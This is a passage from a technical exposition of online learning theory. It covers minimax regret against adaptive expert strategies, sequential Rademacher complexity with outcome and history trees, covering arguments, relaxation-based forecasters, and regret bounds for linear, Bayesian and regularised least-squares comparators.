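For adaptive strategies, part of the exact formula survives. If fair coin flips produce the outcomes, every forecaster loses T/2 on average, so

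minimax regret ≥ ½ E[max Σₜ gₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁) Zₜ],

where gₜ is again the strategy's prediction on the scale from −1 to 1, now as a function of the earlier signs. This inequality is the source of the optimal constant for averages of past bits.

Equality can fail because changing one outcome may change all of a strategy's later predictions. The best strategy's loss can then change by far more than 1, and the value of p that would balance the two outcomes may lie outside [0, 1].

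A game of 110 rounds shows how large the gap can be. Two strategies predict 1 in each of the first ten rounds. If all ten outcomes are 1, one strategy predicts 0 and the other predicts 1 for the remaining 100 rounds. If any of the ten outcomes is 0, both predict 0 for the rest of the game.

An opponent can force an expected regret of at least 3.98 by playing ten ones, on which both strategies have zero loss, and then tossing coins. A forecaster that copies the strategies for the first ten rounds can guarantee exactly this regret. The random-sign formula gives only about 0.004, because ten fair coin flips all come up 1 with probability 1/1,024. A longer opening of ones can make the gap arbitrarily large.

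Fair coin flips make the next outcome unpredictable, but they also determine the histories on which the strategies base their predictions. An opponent can choose the histories on which the strategies disagree most. In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi had no version of the random-sign formula that accounted for this choice, and they left open how to characterise the minimax regret for adaptive strategies.

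## Sequential Rademacher complexity of a set of strategies

Han and colleagues extend the random-sign formula to adaptive strategies by separating the noise from the histories. The noise still comes from random signs, but an opponent chooses the histories and may react to the signs as they appear. The resulting quantity is the sequential Rademacher complexity of the set of strategies, and the minimax regret is at most twice this complexity.

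### Outcome trees and history trees

Let Z₁, …, Z_T be random signs. An outcome tree is a rule that chooses the outcome yₜ of each round from the signs of earlier rounds. For three rounds, it can be drawn as a binary tree with one node for round 1, two for round 2 and four for round 3, with an outcome at each node. The signs determine a path from the top that goes right after a plus and left after a minus, and yₜ is the outcome at the path's round-t node.

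A history tree supplies the past that the strategies see. Its labels sit on the branches instead of the nodes, so the entry hₜ for round t may also depend on that round's own sign Zₜ. Here is one example of each tree, for bits:

| Signs so far | Next outcome | Latest history entry |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | none |
| + | 1 | 1 |
| − | 0 | 0 |
| + + | 1 | 0 |
| + − | 0 | 1 |
| − + | 0 | 1 |
| − − | 1 | 1 |

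The history need not match the outcomes. The outcome of round 1 is always 1, but after a minus the history records a 0.

A strategy's score is the sum of its losses, each multiplied by the sign of its round. Suppose the signs are +, −, +. The strategy "copy the last bit" predicts 1/2 in round 1 and loses 1/2. In round 2 the history is 1, so it predicts 1 and loses nothing. In round 3 the history is 1, 1, so it predicts 1, but the outcome is 0 and it loses 1. Its score is 1/2 − 0 + 1 = 1.5. The strategy "predict the opposite" loses 1/2, 1 and 0, for a score of −0.5. The larger of the two scores is 1.5 for these signs and averages 0.5 over all eight sign sequences.

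The sequential Rademacher complexity is the largest such average that any pair of trees can produce:

C(Π) = sup E[max Σₜ Zₜ ℓ(πₜ(h₁, …, hₜ₋₁), yₜ)].

The maximum is over the strategies π in Π, and the supremum is over outcome trees and history trees.

In Han and colleagues' printed definition, hₜ depends only on the signs before round t, but their proof requires the version above, where it depends on one more sign. For example, suppose the set has one strategy for each list of T bits. Each strategy predicts the bits on its list until an outcome differs, and predicts 1/2 after that. On every sequence, one of these strategies has zero loss, so the minimax regret is T/2. Under the printed definition, the complexity would be only of order √T, because a strategy could keep following the history only by making predictions chosen before the signs, and its score would be a random walk.

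### The main theorem

For every set Π of strategies, Han and colleagues prove that

minimax regret ≤ 2C(Π),

provided that the loss is regular enough for the minimax theorem to apply.

For bits and absolute loss, the outcome tree drops out. With outcomes coded as signs uₜ and predictions as numbers gₜ between −1 and 1, the loss is again (1 − gₜuₜ)/2. The terms Zₜ/2 average to zero. Since the tree fixes uₜ before Zₜ is drawn, −uₜZₜ is itself a random sign and can take the place of Zₜ. The theorem becomes

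minimax regret ≤ sup E[max Σₜ gₜ(h₁, …, hₜ₋₁) Zₜ],

where the supremum is now over history trees alone. The earlier lower bound is half the same expression with the signs themselves as the history.

In the 110-round game, where two strategies disagree only after ten ones, that lower bound was about 0.004, although the minimax regret is 3.98. A history tree can begin with ten ones whatever the signs are. The strategies then disagree for 100 rounds, and the upper bound is the average absolute sum of 100 random signs, which is 7.96.

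### The proof

The first step reverses the order of play. Normally the forecaster commits to pₜ before the opponent chooses yₜ. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game stays the same if the opponent first announces a probability distribution for yₜ and the forecaster replies with the best prediction for it. The forecaster's expected loss is then no larger than that of any strategy π, because the forecaster could make the same prediction as π. Write πₜ for the strategy's prediction and yₜ′ for a second, independent draw from the announced distribution. The minimax regret is then at most the largest value that the opponent can achieve for

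E[max Σₜ (E[ℓ(πₜ, yₜ′)] − ℓ(πₜ, yₜ))],

where the inner expectation is over yₜ′ alone.

Next, we move the inner expectation outside the maximum. This cannot decrease the value, because the maximising strategy may now also depend on the second draws. Round t contributes ℓ(πₜ, yₜ′) − ℓ(πₜ, yₜ).

The two draws have the same distribution, so exchanging them leaves the expected value unchanged. Toss a fair coin in each round to decide whether to exchange them. An exchange reverses the sign of that round's difference, which puts a factor Zₜ in front of it. It also changes the past that strategies see in later rounds. The history entry hₜ is yₜ if Zₜ = 1 and yₜ′ if Zₜ = −1, and the sum becomes

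Σₜ Zₜ (ℓ(πₜ, yₜ′) − ℓ(πₜ, yₜ)), with πₜ = πₜ(h₁, …, hₜ₋₁).

At this stage every history entry is still one of the two outcomes in the same round's losses. The last step drops this link and lets the opponent choose histories and outcomes separately. The sum then splits into two parts, one for each loss. Since Zₜ and −Zₜ have the same distribution, each part is at most C(Π) on average, which gives the factor of 2. ∎

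*Logistic Regression* (2018) uses the same argument for comparators that depend on past outcomes, and calls the separation a "pessimistic upper bound". Han and colleagues also allow for opponents whose outcomes must obey known constraints, such as changing slowly. The histories must then obey the constraints along every path, but the outcomes inside the losses need not.

The proof shows that a good forecaster exists but does not construct one. In the reversed game, the forecaster predicts after seeing the opponent's distribution, which a real opponent never announces.

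### Copying or opposing the last bit

For the pair "copy the last bit" and "predict the opposite", gₜ is hₜ₋₁ or −hₜ₋₁, with bits coded as signs. Both strategies predict 1/2 in the first round, which is 0 on this scale. The better score is therefore

|h₁Z₂ + h₂Z₃ + … + h_{T−1}Z_T|.

Each hₜ₋₁ is fixed before Zₜ appears, so for any history tree, every product is a fresh random sign. The upper bound is the expected absolute value of a sum of T − 1 random signs. For T = 1,000 the bound is 25.2, exactly the same as for the two constants "always 0" and "always 1".

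The agreement can be explained by recording whether each bit equals the one before, instead of the bit itself. Copying then means always predicting "same", and opposing means always predicting "different". This is Cover's game with one round fewer, so the minimax regret is 12.6, half the upper bound. Exponential weights guarantees regret of at most 18.6 for the same pair, so the general theorem does not always give the best available bound.

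### Static experts and Markov rules

The predictions of static experts don't depend on the history, so the bound becomes the ordinary Rademacher average. Under absolute loss, the bound is twice the exact value that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi found, but the method of Han and colleagues also applies to other losses. If predictions and outcomes lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is convex in the prediction with slope at most L, the regret is at most 2L times the Rademacher average.

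For rules that use the last k bits, the best rule in hindsight scores the absolute sum of the signs in each context. If a context comes up n times on average, its absolute sum averages at most √n. Adding up the 2^k contexts gives

Regret ≤ √(2^k T).

For k = 5 and T = 10,000 this is 566, compared with 333 from exponential weights and a lower bound of 226. For any finite alphabet of s symbols, Han and colleagues count the s^(s^k) rules and bound the complexity by √(2s^k T ln s). Both bounds grow at the right rate in T and k, but their constants are larger than necessary.

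### From fixed functions to strategies

The theory was first developed for fixed functions. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) uses a single tree, because a fixed function's loss in round t depends only on what the opponent presents in that round. Exchanging the two draws in the proof therefore doesn't affect later rounds. With strategies, the exchange also changes the history that later predictions depend on, so the proof has to track that history.

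In a history tree, each past extends the previous one. Treating the whole past as the input to a fixed function loses this constraint, because the opponent in the theory of fixed functions may choose unrelated inputs and so could present a different invented past in every round.

The difference can be large. For example, suppose each strategy predicts 1/2 for ten rounds, looks up the first ten bits in its own table, and predicts the bit it finds there for the rest of the game. There are 2^1,024 such tables, but once the first ten bits are known, every strategy is either "always 0" or "always 1". Over 10,000 rounds, the bound from history trees is about 80, and the minimax regret is about 40. If the opponent could choose a new ten-bit opening in every round, each of the 1,024 table entries would come up nine or ten times, and the bound would be at least 2,520.

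### Side information and a lower bound

In supervised prediction, each round begins with side information xₜ, such as today's air pressure. A strategy may use all the side information so far as well as the past outcomes. For outcomes between −1 and 1 and a convex loss with slope at most L, Han and colleagues prove that

minimax regret ≤ 2L sup E[max Σₜ Zₜ πₜ(x₁, …, xₜ, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)],

where one tree supplies the side information and another supplies the past outcomes.

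This proof removes the loss function at the start. By convexity, the forecaster's loss exceeds a strategy's loss by at most s(pₜ − πₜ), where s is the slope of the loss at pₜ. The opponent does best with a slope of L or −L, and multiplying a random sign by either slope only rescales it.

The remaining expression is linear in the predictions, so adding every mixture of the strategies to the class does not change the bound. Rakhlin and colleagues list this property for fixed functions. Under squared loss, a mixture can have lower loss than any of its components, so adding mixtures may increase the actual regret, but the same bound still holds.

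For the absolute loss |p − y|, using random signs as the outcomes again gives a lower bound. The minimax regret is at least

sup E[max Σₜ Zₜ πₜ(x₁, …, xₜ, Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁)].

If the strategies ignore past outcomes, the lower bound is exactly half the upper bound, so the complexity determines the minimax regret to within a factor of 2. If they use past outcomes, the history in the lower bound depends on the random signs, as in the game without side information.

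Threshold rules show why the side information must be modeled as a tree. Each rule answers 1 if x is above some number and 0 otherwise. If the values of x come in increasing order, the rules' answers form lists with one switch, and the minimax regret is at most about 98 over 10,000 rounds. But an opponent who chooses x adaptively can start in the middle of an interval, toss a coin for the answer, and continue in the half where some threshold still fits all the answers. After T rounds, some threshold has made no mistakes, while every forecaster has made T/2 mistakes on average.

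If the forecaster knows all the values of x in advance, the opponent loses this advantage. *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* (2025) bounds regret in that setting by the ordinary Rademacher complexity. This gives a useful bound for functions of bounded variation, which include thresholds, even though their sequential dimension is infinite.

### Covers on a history tree

To bound the complexity of an infinite set of strategies, Han and colleagues define covers on a fixed history tree. A cover at scale α is a finite set of prediction trees. For every strategy and every sequence of signs, some tree in the set must differ from the strategy's predictions by at most α per round on average. The choice of tree may depend on the sequence.

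For the strategies that look up the first ten bits, two trees are therefore enough, one that predicts 0 after round 10 and one that predicts 1.

With predictions between −1 and 1, and N(α) for the size of the smallest cover, a single cover gives

E[max Σₜ Zₜ πₜ] ≤ αT + √(2T ln N(α)).

For the ten-bit example, α = 0 and N = 2 give a bound of 118 over 10,000 rounds. The chained forecaster of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, which requires strategies to be close after every history, has a weaker bound of 1,884.

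Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi had already allowed the representative to depend on the sequence, but only when they used a cover at one scale. Covers on a history tree make chaining possible under the weaker requirement. If N₂(δ) counts covers by root-mean-square distance, then

E[max Σₜ Zₜ πₜ] ≤ 4αT + 12√T ∫ √(ln N₂(δ)) dδ,

with δ running from α to 1 and any choice of α. The constants are too large for good numerical bounds in short games, but the rate is often right. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) uses the same trees and covers as standard tools.

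The cover may depend on the whole history tree, including branches the game never reaches. A forecaster doesn't know the tree, so it cannot in general run exponential weights over the cover. The ten-bit example is an exception, since the same two predictors work on every tree.

### Covering fixed classifiers with adaptive experts

Adaptive experts are also useful when every member of the comparison class is a fixed function. In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009) replace an infinite class of classifiers, which answer 0 or 1 to each question xₜ, with a finite list of experts whose answers depend on the questions so far.

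The size of the list depends on the class's Littlestone dimension d. This is the greatest depth of a complete binary tree of questions for which every path of answers agrees with some classifier in the class. For thresholds it is infinite, because the opponent can keep halving the interval.

Littlestone's own algorithm is for the case where some classifier answers every question correctly. It keeps all classifiers that fit the answers so far. For a new question, it divides them into those that answer 0 and those that answer 1, and predicts the answer of the group with the larger dimension. Each mistake leaves a group with a smaller dimension, so the algorithm makes at most d mistakes.

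When no classifier is perfect, Ben-David and colleagues turn this algorithm into experts, one for each set of at most d rounds:

1. The expert runs Littlestone's algorithm on the questions, without using the true answers.
2. In the chosen rounds, it predicts the opposite of what the algorithm would predict.
3. After every round, it updates the algorithm as if its own prediction had been correct.

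For every classifier f and every sequence of questions, one of these experts makes exactly the same predictions as f. To find it, run Littlestone's algorithm with f's answers as the truth and note the rounds in which it errs. There are at most d of them, and the expert with that set of rounds reverses exactly those errors. ∎

For d ≥ 1 and T ≥ 2, the number of experts is at most about T^d, so exponential weights gives

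Regret ≤ √(½ d T ln T).

Suppose, for example, that each question is a whole number and each classifier answers 1 to one particular number and 0 to all others. This infinite class has d = 1. One expert always answers 0. Each of the others answers 0 until its chosen round, then answers 1 in that round and whenever that round's number appears again. For 10,000 rounds there are 10,001 experts, and the regret is at most 215. Ben-David and colleagues proved a general lower bound of √(dT/8), which is 35 here, and left open whether the factor √(ln T) between the two rates was necessary.

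Noga Alon and colleagues showed in 2021 that it was not. Their proof uses a probability distribution over experts under which a random expert has a guaranteed chance of approximating any given classifier. *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma* (Shao and Tao, 2026) proves that a finite list of experts also suffices. For classifiers with Littlestone dimension d, (C/δ)^d experts are enough to match every classifier on all but a fraction δ of the rounds, where C is a universal constant. The size of the list does not depend on T, and the same list works for every sequence of questions.

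The whole-number example shows that allowing a few errors can remove the dependence on T. With δ = 1%, the expert that always answers 0 is good enough for any classifier whose number comes up in at most 1% of the rounds. At most 100 numbers come up in 1% of the rounds or more. Expert m answers 0 until the mth number to reach that threshold has done so, and from then on answers 1 to that number. It misses only the number's earlier occurrences, so 101 experts suffice for a game of any length.

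For general classes, Shao and Tao let Littlestone's algorithm correct its errors only in a small random sample of rounds, so the number of possible sets of corrections no longer grows with T. A further construction avoids an extra logarithm by having the experts share their later predictions. They also prove that the exponent d is optimal. For d = 2 and errors in 1% of the rounds, some class needs more than 625 experts in long games.

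Their theorem extends to functions with values between 0 and 1. For root-mean-square distance, it gives covers whose size does not depend on T, which Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari had asked for. For classifiers, such a cover has at most (C/δ)^(2d) members. The logarithm of this bound grows slowly enough as δ shrinks that the chaining integral is finite, which again gives regret of order √(dT).

### Where the bound is loose

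A bigger problem than the factor of 2 is that separating histories from outcomes can turn a constant regret into a bound that grows with T. Suppose that as long as every outcome has been 1, the first of two strategies predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. After the first outcome of 0, both predict 0 for the rest of the game.

A forecaster can predict 1/2 in the first round, then 1 until the first 0 appears, and 0 from then on. Its regret is exactly 1/2 on every sequence, which equals the random-sign lower bound. The upper bound for 1,000 rounds is much larger, 25.2, because it allows a history tree that contains only ones while the signs vary freely, and on that tree the strategies' predictions always differ.

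The upper bound is loose because of the last step of the proof. Before that step, the history could continue with a 1 for both values of the sign only if both draws were 1, in which case their losses would cancel. In the 110-round game the upper bound was within a factor of 2 and the lower bound was nearly useless, whereas here the lower bound is close and the upper bound is nearly useless.

Sequential Rademacher complexity also gives loose bounds for squared loss. Its rate is typically √T or worse, whereas regret against the best fixed guess grows only logarithmically. *Online Nonparametric Regression* (2014) introduces an offset version, which subtracts a multiple of the squared predictions from the sum. For example, if every prediction is a constant a, the offset sum is a(Z₁ + … + Z_T) − ca²T, and the average of its maximum over a is at most 1/(4c) for every T. Without the subtracted term,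 the average maximum over a between −1 and 1 grows like √T.

The offset does not help with very large classes. If the logarithm of the cover size grows like (1/α)^p with p > 2, the curvature of squared loss no longer improves the rate. For regression with fixed functions, the 2014 paper proved a matching lower bound only for some classes of a given size. *A Gapped Scale-Sensitive Dimension and Lower Bounds for Offset Rademacher Complexity* (2025) proves lower bounds that hold for every class.

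## From complexity bounds to forecasting algorithms

The complexity bound guarantees that a good forecaster exists but doesn't provide one. One could compute optimal predictions by working backwards from the last round, as in the exact formula for static experts, but for general strategies this requires a separate value for every history. There are about 10³⁰ histories of 100 bits. *Relax and Randomize* (Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan, 2012) replaces the exact values with upper bounds that are easier to compute, and derives a forecaster from them.

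### Admissible relaxations

A relaxation is a function Rel that assigns a number to every history, including the empty one. It is admissible if it meets two conditions:

1. After the last round, Rel(y₁, …, y_T) is at least minus the total loss of the best strategy.
2. Before each round t, the forecaster has a prediction pₜ, possibly random, such that for every outcome yₜ

E[ℓ(pₜ, yₜ)] + Rel(y₁, …, yₜ) ≤ Rel(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

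A forecaster that makes these predictions has expected regret of at most Rel(∅), the value before the game starts. By condition 2, its expected loss in each round is at most the drop in Rel. Over the whole game, its expected loss is then at most Rel(∅) − Rel(y₁, …, y_T), which by condition 1 is at most Rel(∅) plus the best strategy's loss. ∎

The earlier proof for exponential weights has this form. For N experts with losses between 0 and 1, the relaxation is

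Rel(y₁, …, yₜ) = (1/η) ln Σᵢ exp(−η Lᵢ(t)) + η(T − t)/8.

Condition 1 holds because the sum is at least its largest term, and condition 2 is the one-round step that uses Hoeffding's inequality. The relaxation's starting value is the earlier regret bound. Rakhlin and colleagues use a similar relaxation but choose the η that minimizes the relaxation in each round, so the learning rate needs no separate tuning.

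*Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) restates relaxations as supermartingales, which are quantities that do not rise on average. Here the quantity is the forecaster's loss so far plus Rel.

The complexity bound itself supplies a relaxation for any set of strategies. Han and colleagues keep the actual losses for past rounds and use random signs and trees only for future rounds:

sup E[max (2 Σ_{s>t} Zₛ ℓ(πₛ, yₛ′) − Σ_{s≤t} ℓ(πₛ, yₛ))].

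The supremum is over the trees that supply the future outcomes yₛ′ and the future histories. It equals twice the sequential Rademacher complexity before the game and minus the best strategy's loss after round T. Condition 2 follows from applying the exchange argument from the complexity bound to a single round. The resulting forecaster attains the bound, but each prediction requires a search for the worst trees over all remaining rounds, so a practical algorithm needs a relaxation without trees.

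### Random playout

If a relaxation contains only an average over future signs, the forecaster doesn't have to compute the average. It can draw one random sequence of signs for the remaining rounds, make the best prediction for that sequence, and draw new signs in the next round. Rakhlin and colleagues call this random playout, after programs that evaluate a move by playing the rest of the game at random.

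The opponent chooses yₜ without knowing the signs drawn in round t, so it can't do better than an opponent who sees them first. For the relaxations in question, even that opponent gains too little to violate condition 2. A simpler argument applies when the loss is linear in the prediction, because a random prediction then has the same expected loss as the average prediction.

Follow the perturbed leader, which descends from Hannan's 1957 method, is an algorithm of this kind. It adds random noise to the past losses and picks the action with the lowest resulting total. Rakhlin and colleagues show that the noise can stand in for future rounds.

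Others have since extended the framework. *An Improved Relaxation for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2023) adapts it to a forecaster that learns only the cost of the action it chose. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) adapts it to opponents who must draw their questions from distributions that are not too concentrated.

### Linear strategies that use the whole history

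Han and colleagues apply the method to strategies for which gradient descent's bound of √(kT) is useless, because k = T. Predictions and outcomes lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is the product pₜyₜ, so the forecaster gains when its prediction and the outcome have opposite signs. A strategy θ predicts

θ₁y₁ + θ₂y₂ + … + θₜ₋₁yₜ₋₁, with |θ₁| + |θ₂| + … ≤ 1.

The set of such coefficient lists is the ℓ₁ ball. Each coefficient belongs to a particular round, so θ₃ always multiplies the third outcome. This class differs from the one in which coefficients belong to lags, although Han and colleagues present the change as a renumbering. The result depends on the difference, because if coefficients belonged to lags, the class would include a delayed copy of the data for every lag. By the earlier argument for averages of past bits, k such copies force regret of order √(T ln k) in long games for every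 fixed k, so no bound of order √T could hold.

With coefficients tied to rounds, every strategy is a mixture of very simple ones. Each of these predicts 0 up to some round i and then predicts yᵢ, or −yᵢ, for the rest of the game. The loss is linear, so no mixture does better than its best component, and no strategy in the class loses less than

−maxₛ |yₛ + yₛ₊₁ + … + y_T|.

This suggests a relaxation. Complete the observed sequence with imaginary random signs, and take the average of the largest sum from any round to the end:

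Rel(y₁, …, yₜ) = E maxₛ |sum of rounds s to T in y₁, …, yₜ, Zₜ₊₁, …, Z_T|.

Condition 1 holds by the previous formula. For condition 2, write Φ(y) for the value of Rel if the outcome of round t is y, and let the forecaster predict

pₜ = (Φ(−1) − Φ(1))/2.

This lies between −1 and 1, because changing y changes Φ by at most the same amount. For yₜ = 1 and for yₜ = −1, the loss plus the new value of Rel is then (Φ(1) + Φ(−1))/2. That is the average of Φ over a random sign in round t, which is exactly Rel(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). Φ is convex, so an outcome between −1 and 1 can't give a larger total. ∎

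The regret is therefore at most the average of the largest |Zₛ + … + Z_T| over all s, which is about 1.25√T, or about 125 over 10,000 rounds. Coin flips show that no forecaster can improve on this bound by more than 1. Han and colleagues multiply the imaginary signs by 2, as in the general theorem, and this doubles the bound. *Relax and Localize*, a longer version of *Relax and Randomize*, notes that the factor of 2 is sometimes unnecessary, for instance in binary prediction under absolute loss.

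To see how the playout works, suppose the first three outcomes of a five-round game are all 1. If the imaginary sign for round 5 is 1, the largest sum is 5 if the round 4 outcome is 1 and 3 if it is −1, so the forecaster predicts −1. If the imaginary sign is −1, these sums are 3 and 2, so it predicts −1/2. On average it predicts −3/4, so its expected gain is positive if the round 4 outcome is 1.

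The standard alternative is mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent that measures its steps by a distance suited to the set of coefficients. Its regret bound is of order √(T log T), as is the bound for exponential weights over the 2(T − 1) simple strategies. The exponential weights bound is 445 for 10,000 rounds and 5,387 for a million, compared with 1,253 for a million rounds under the method without the logarithmic factor. As with monotone experts, the extra logarithm comes from treating similar strategies as unrelated.

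Drawing a sign for every remaining round is slow in a long game. Han and colleagues replace the signs with normal variables, so the imaginary sums follow Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The prediction then depends on the path only through its maximum, minimum and end point, whose joint distribution has a known formula. The forecaster needs to keep only the largest and smallest sums so far. It can update these with a few operations, so the time per round does not grow with the length of the game. The normal variables must be scaled up by √(π/2) to have an average size of 1, which raises the bound from 125 to about 157 if the unnecessary factor of 2 is left out.

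### Other limits on the coefficients

Similar bounds hold for other sets of coefficients if the outcomes obey a matching limit. Here ‖θ‖ₚ means (Σ|θᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The table gives the rates from Han and colleagues, without constants. The exponent β describes how large the outcomes may be in total.

| Coefficients | Outcomes | Complexity bound | Mirror-descent guarantee |
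|---|---|---|---|
| ‖θ‖₁ ≤ 1 | each at most 1 in size | √T | √(T log T) |
| ‖θ‖ₚ ≤ 1, q ≥ 2 | ‖y‖_q ≤ T^β | T^(β+1/2) | √(q−1) · T^(β+1/2) |
| ‖θ‖ₚ ≤ 1, q between 1 and 2 | ‖y‖_q ≤ T^β | T^(β+1/2) | T^(β+1/q) |
| each at most 1 in size | Σ\|yᵢ\| ≤ T^β | T^(β+1/2) | T |

These strategies can predict values larger than 1, so the forecaster needs the same range. For q between 1 and 2, the guarantee for mirror descent is worse by a factor of T^(1/q − 1/2). With q = 1.5 and a million rounds, that factor is 10.

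The gap between the two rates in the last row matters less than it seems to, because a forecaster that always predicts 0 has regret of at most T^(2β)/2, which is below both rates whenever β < 1/2. For example, with β = 1/4 and a million rounds, the complexity bound is about 32,000 and the mirror-descent guarantee is a million. But the outcomes then add up to at most 32 in absolute value, and the forecaster that always predicts 0 has regret of at most 500.

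Han and colleagues found an efficient algorithm only for the first row and left the others open.

### Bayesian estimators indexed by their prior

The comparators can also be statistical procedures. Suppose a statistician models bits as independent tosses of a coin with an unknown probability of 1, and describes prior beliefs about that probability by a Beta(α, β) distribution. With α and β above 1, the most probable value after t − 1 bits, n of them ones, is

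(n + a)/(t − 1 + a + b), where a = α − 1 and b = β − 1.

The prior has the same effect as having already seen *a* ones and *b* zeros. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the statistician starts with a probability of 2/3 that the next bit is a one, and lowers it to 1/2 after seeing a zero. Each prior gives one strategy, which predicts the next bit with this probability.

For absolute loss, Han and colleagues consider every α > 1 and every β up to a fixed limit, and state a regret bound of order √T. That rate is correct, but the relaxation they give for it can't be admissible. It omits α − 1 from the numerator of the prediction. Its starting value also stays bounded as T grows, but outcomes chosen by coin flips force regret of about 0.2√T, because the class includes the running average and, as α grows, strategies arbitrarily close to "always 1".

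A corrected argument starts from the strategy itself. Let mₜ be the average of the past bits. The prediction is a weighted average of mₜ, 1 and 0, with weights

(t − 1)/(t − 1 + a + b), a/(t − 1 + a + b) and b/(t − 1 + a + b).

The weights on 1 and on 0 only fall over time. Let the forecaster choose two numbers Aₜ and Bₜ between 0 and 1, and predict

pₜ = mₜ + Aₜ(1 − mₜ) − Bₜmₜ.

When outcomes are bits, absolute loss is linear in the prediction, so the regret splits into two parts, one for Aₜ against the weight on 1 and one for Bₜ against the weight on 0. Any falling sequence of weights is a mixture of sequences that equal 1 up to some round and 0 afterwards. Each part is therefore a game like the one for the ℓ₁ ball, except that the sums start at the first round rather than end at the last. A similar relaxation bounds the regret in each part by the average maximum of a random walk, about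 0.8√T. The total regret is at most 1.6√T, or 160 over 10,000 rounds, for all α and β above 1 at once, though the limit on β is unnecessary.

This forecaster also takes only constant time per round. To choose Aₜ, it tracks how much less "always 1" would have lost so far than the running average, and the distance d by which this lead is below its past maximum. It then draws the maximum N of an imaginary random walk over the rounds after t, and sets Aₜ to (N + 1 − d)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. It chooses Bₜ in the same way, with "always 0" in place of "always 1". Han and colleagues proposed a forecaster that takes time of order T log T per round, and asked whether a faster one with regret of order √T exists.

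### What competing with all priors guarantees when the model is wrong

The coin model assumes that the bits are independent and that their probability never changes, but the regret bound holds for any sequence. Over 10,000 rounds, the forecaster's total loss is at most 160 more than that of the estimator with the best prior. Han and colleagues describe such bounds as a form of robustness, since they remain valid when no model is correct.

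Suppose it rains for 5,000 days and then stays dry for 5,000. The coin model is wrong here, and every fixed prediction loses 5,000. With the best prior, the estimator stays close to the running average and loses about 3,466, so the forecaster loses at most about 3,626. No prior produces the comparator that switches once from rain to dry and loses nothing.

On the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the guarantee is useless because every estimator in the class loses at least 5,000. Each estimator's prediction falls slightly after every 0, just before a 1. No choice of prior can fix this, because the model ignores the order of the bits.

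A correct model guarantees little if the estimator doesn't suit the loss. If it rains independently on 30% of days, an estimator close to 0.3 has a total absolute loss of about 4,200 over 10,000 days, while "always 0" loses about 3,000. If β is limited, as in the class of Han and colleagues, the influence of every prior fades over a long game, and even the best estimator loses close to 0.42 per day on average. Without the limit, large values of β bring the strategies arbitrarily close to "always 0". Han and colleagues suggest rounding each estimate to 0 or 1, which suits absolute loss better, and note that a standard expert algorithm can compete with the rounded strategies.

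A more common Bayesian approach is to fix one prior and average the predictions of all the models in a set. This often works well under log loss. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) shows that such averages attain the minimax regret in the long run for various families of distributions, if the prior is a suitable variant of the Jeffreys prior. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice meant to favour no parameter value. *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (2021) constructs a single estimator with near-optimal regret both on arbitrary sequences and on independent draws from distributions outside the model.

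For more general sets of models, a Bayesian predictor can do much worse when no model in the set generates the data. If some model in the set does generate the data, the best prior's loss exceeds that of any other predictor by at most order log T, according to *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020). But *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes a set for which this guarantee fails when the data may come from any source. For every prior, there is a source on which the regret against the best model grows in proportion to T, although a non-Bayesian predictor keeps its average regret close to zero on all sources. This failure applies to a prior chosen in advance. The best prior in hindsight can depend on the source and put all its weight on the best model, so competing with all priors is still at least as hard as competing with all models.

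### Regularised least squares

In regularised least squares, each round begins with a vector of features xₜ. Outcomes lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is squared. A strategy has a penalty λ and a starting point w₀. Before each round it finds the vector w that minimises

Σ (⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)² + λ‖w − w₀‖²

over the past rounds, and it predicts ⟨w, xₜ⟩, cut off at −1 and 1. A large λ keeps w near w₀, and in the limit the strategy always predicts ⟨w₀, xₜ⟩.

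Han and colleagues take all starting points and feature vectors of length at most 1 and all penalties of at least λ_min, and prove that the minimax regret is at most a constant times

√(T log(T/λ_min)).

Their proof uses a cover of the class. Changing 1/λ by δ/T moves the fitted vector by at most about 2δ, so a cover needs a number of penalties proportional to T/(λ_min δ). The bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, so λ_min can be as small as 1/T without making the bound much larger. The starting points contribute a term of order √(T log T), regardless of the number of features. The proof gives no algorithm, and Han and colleagues left open whether an efficient one exists.

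If no prediction needs cutting off, however, an older algorithm does better when there are few features. The reason is that a least-squares strategy never has a lower total loss than the best fixed vector. Let Fₜ be the smallest value of the penalty plus the squared errors of the first t rounds. The vector used in round t attains Fₜ₋₁, and adding its error in round t gives at least Fₜ, so its loss in that round is at least Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁. Since F₀ = 0, its total loss is at least F_T, which is no smaller than the loss of the best fixed vector. ∎

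It is therefore enough to compete with fixed vectors. The forecaster of Vovk, Azoury and Warmuth, run with penalty λ_min/2, has regret of at most

λ_min + d ln(1 + 2T/(λ_min d))

against all these strategies for d features. With ten features, λ_min = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this is 77. If the features are known beforehand, *Uniform regret bounds over R^d for the sequential linear regression problem* (2018) gives a simple forecaster with regret of d ln T plus a constant against vectors of any length. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) proves a guarantee of the same kind for ridge regression, which is the least-squares strategy with w₀ = 0, after cutting off its predictions. One member of the class can therefore compete with all the others.

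Cutting off the comparators' predictions as well can lower their loss below that of the best fixed vector. For example, if a single feature takes the values 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in turn and every outcome is 1, the best fixed coefficient loses 0.97. A strategy with w₀ = 1 and a tiny penalty loses 0.81 in the first round. Its later predictions overshoot, but the cut-off reduces them to exactly 1, so it loses nothing more. The bound of Han and colleagues remains useful for strategies of this kind and for problems with more features than rounds.

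### Follow the regularised leader

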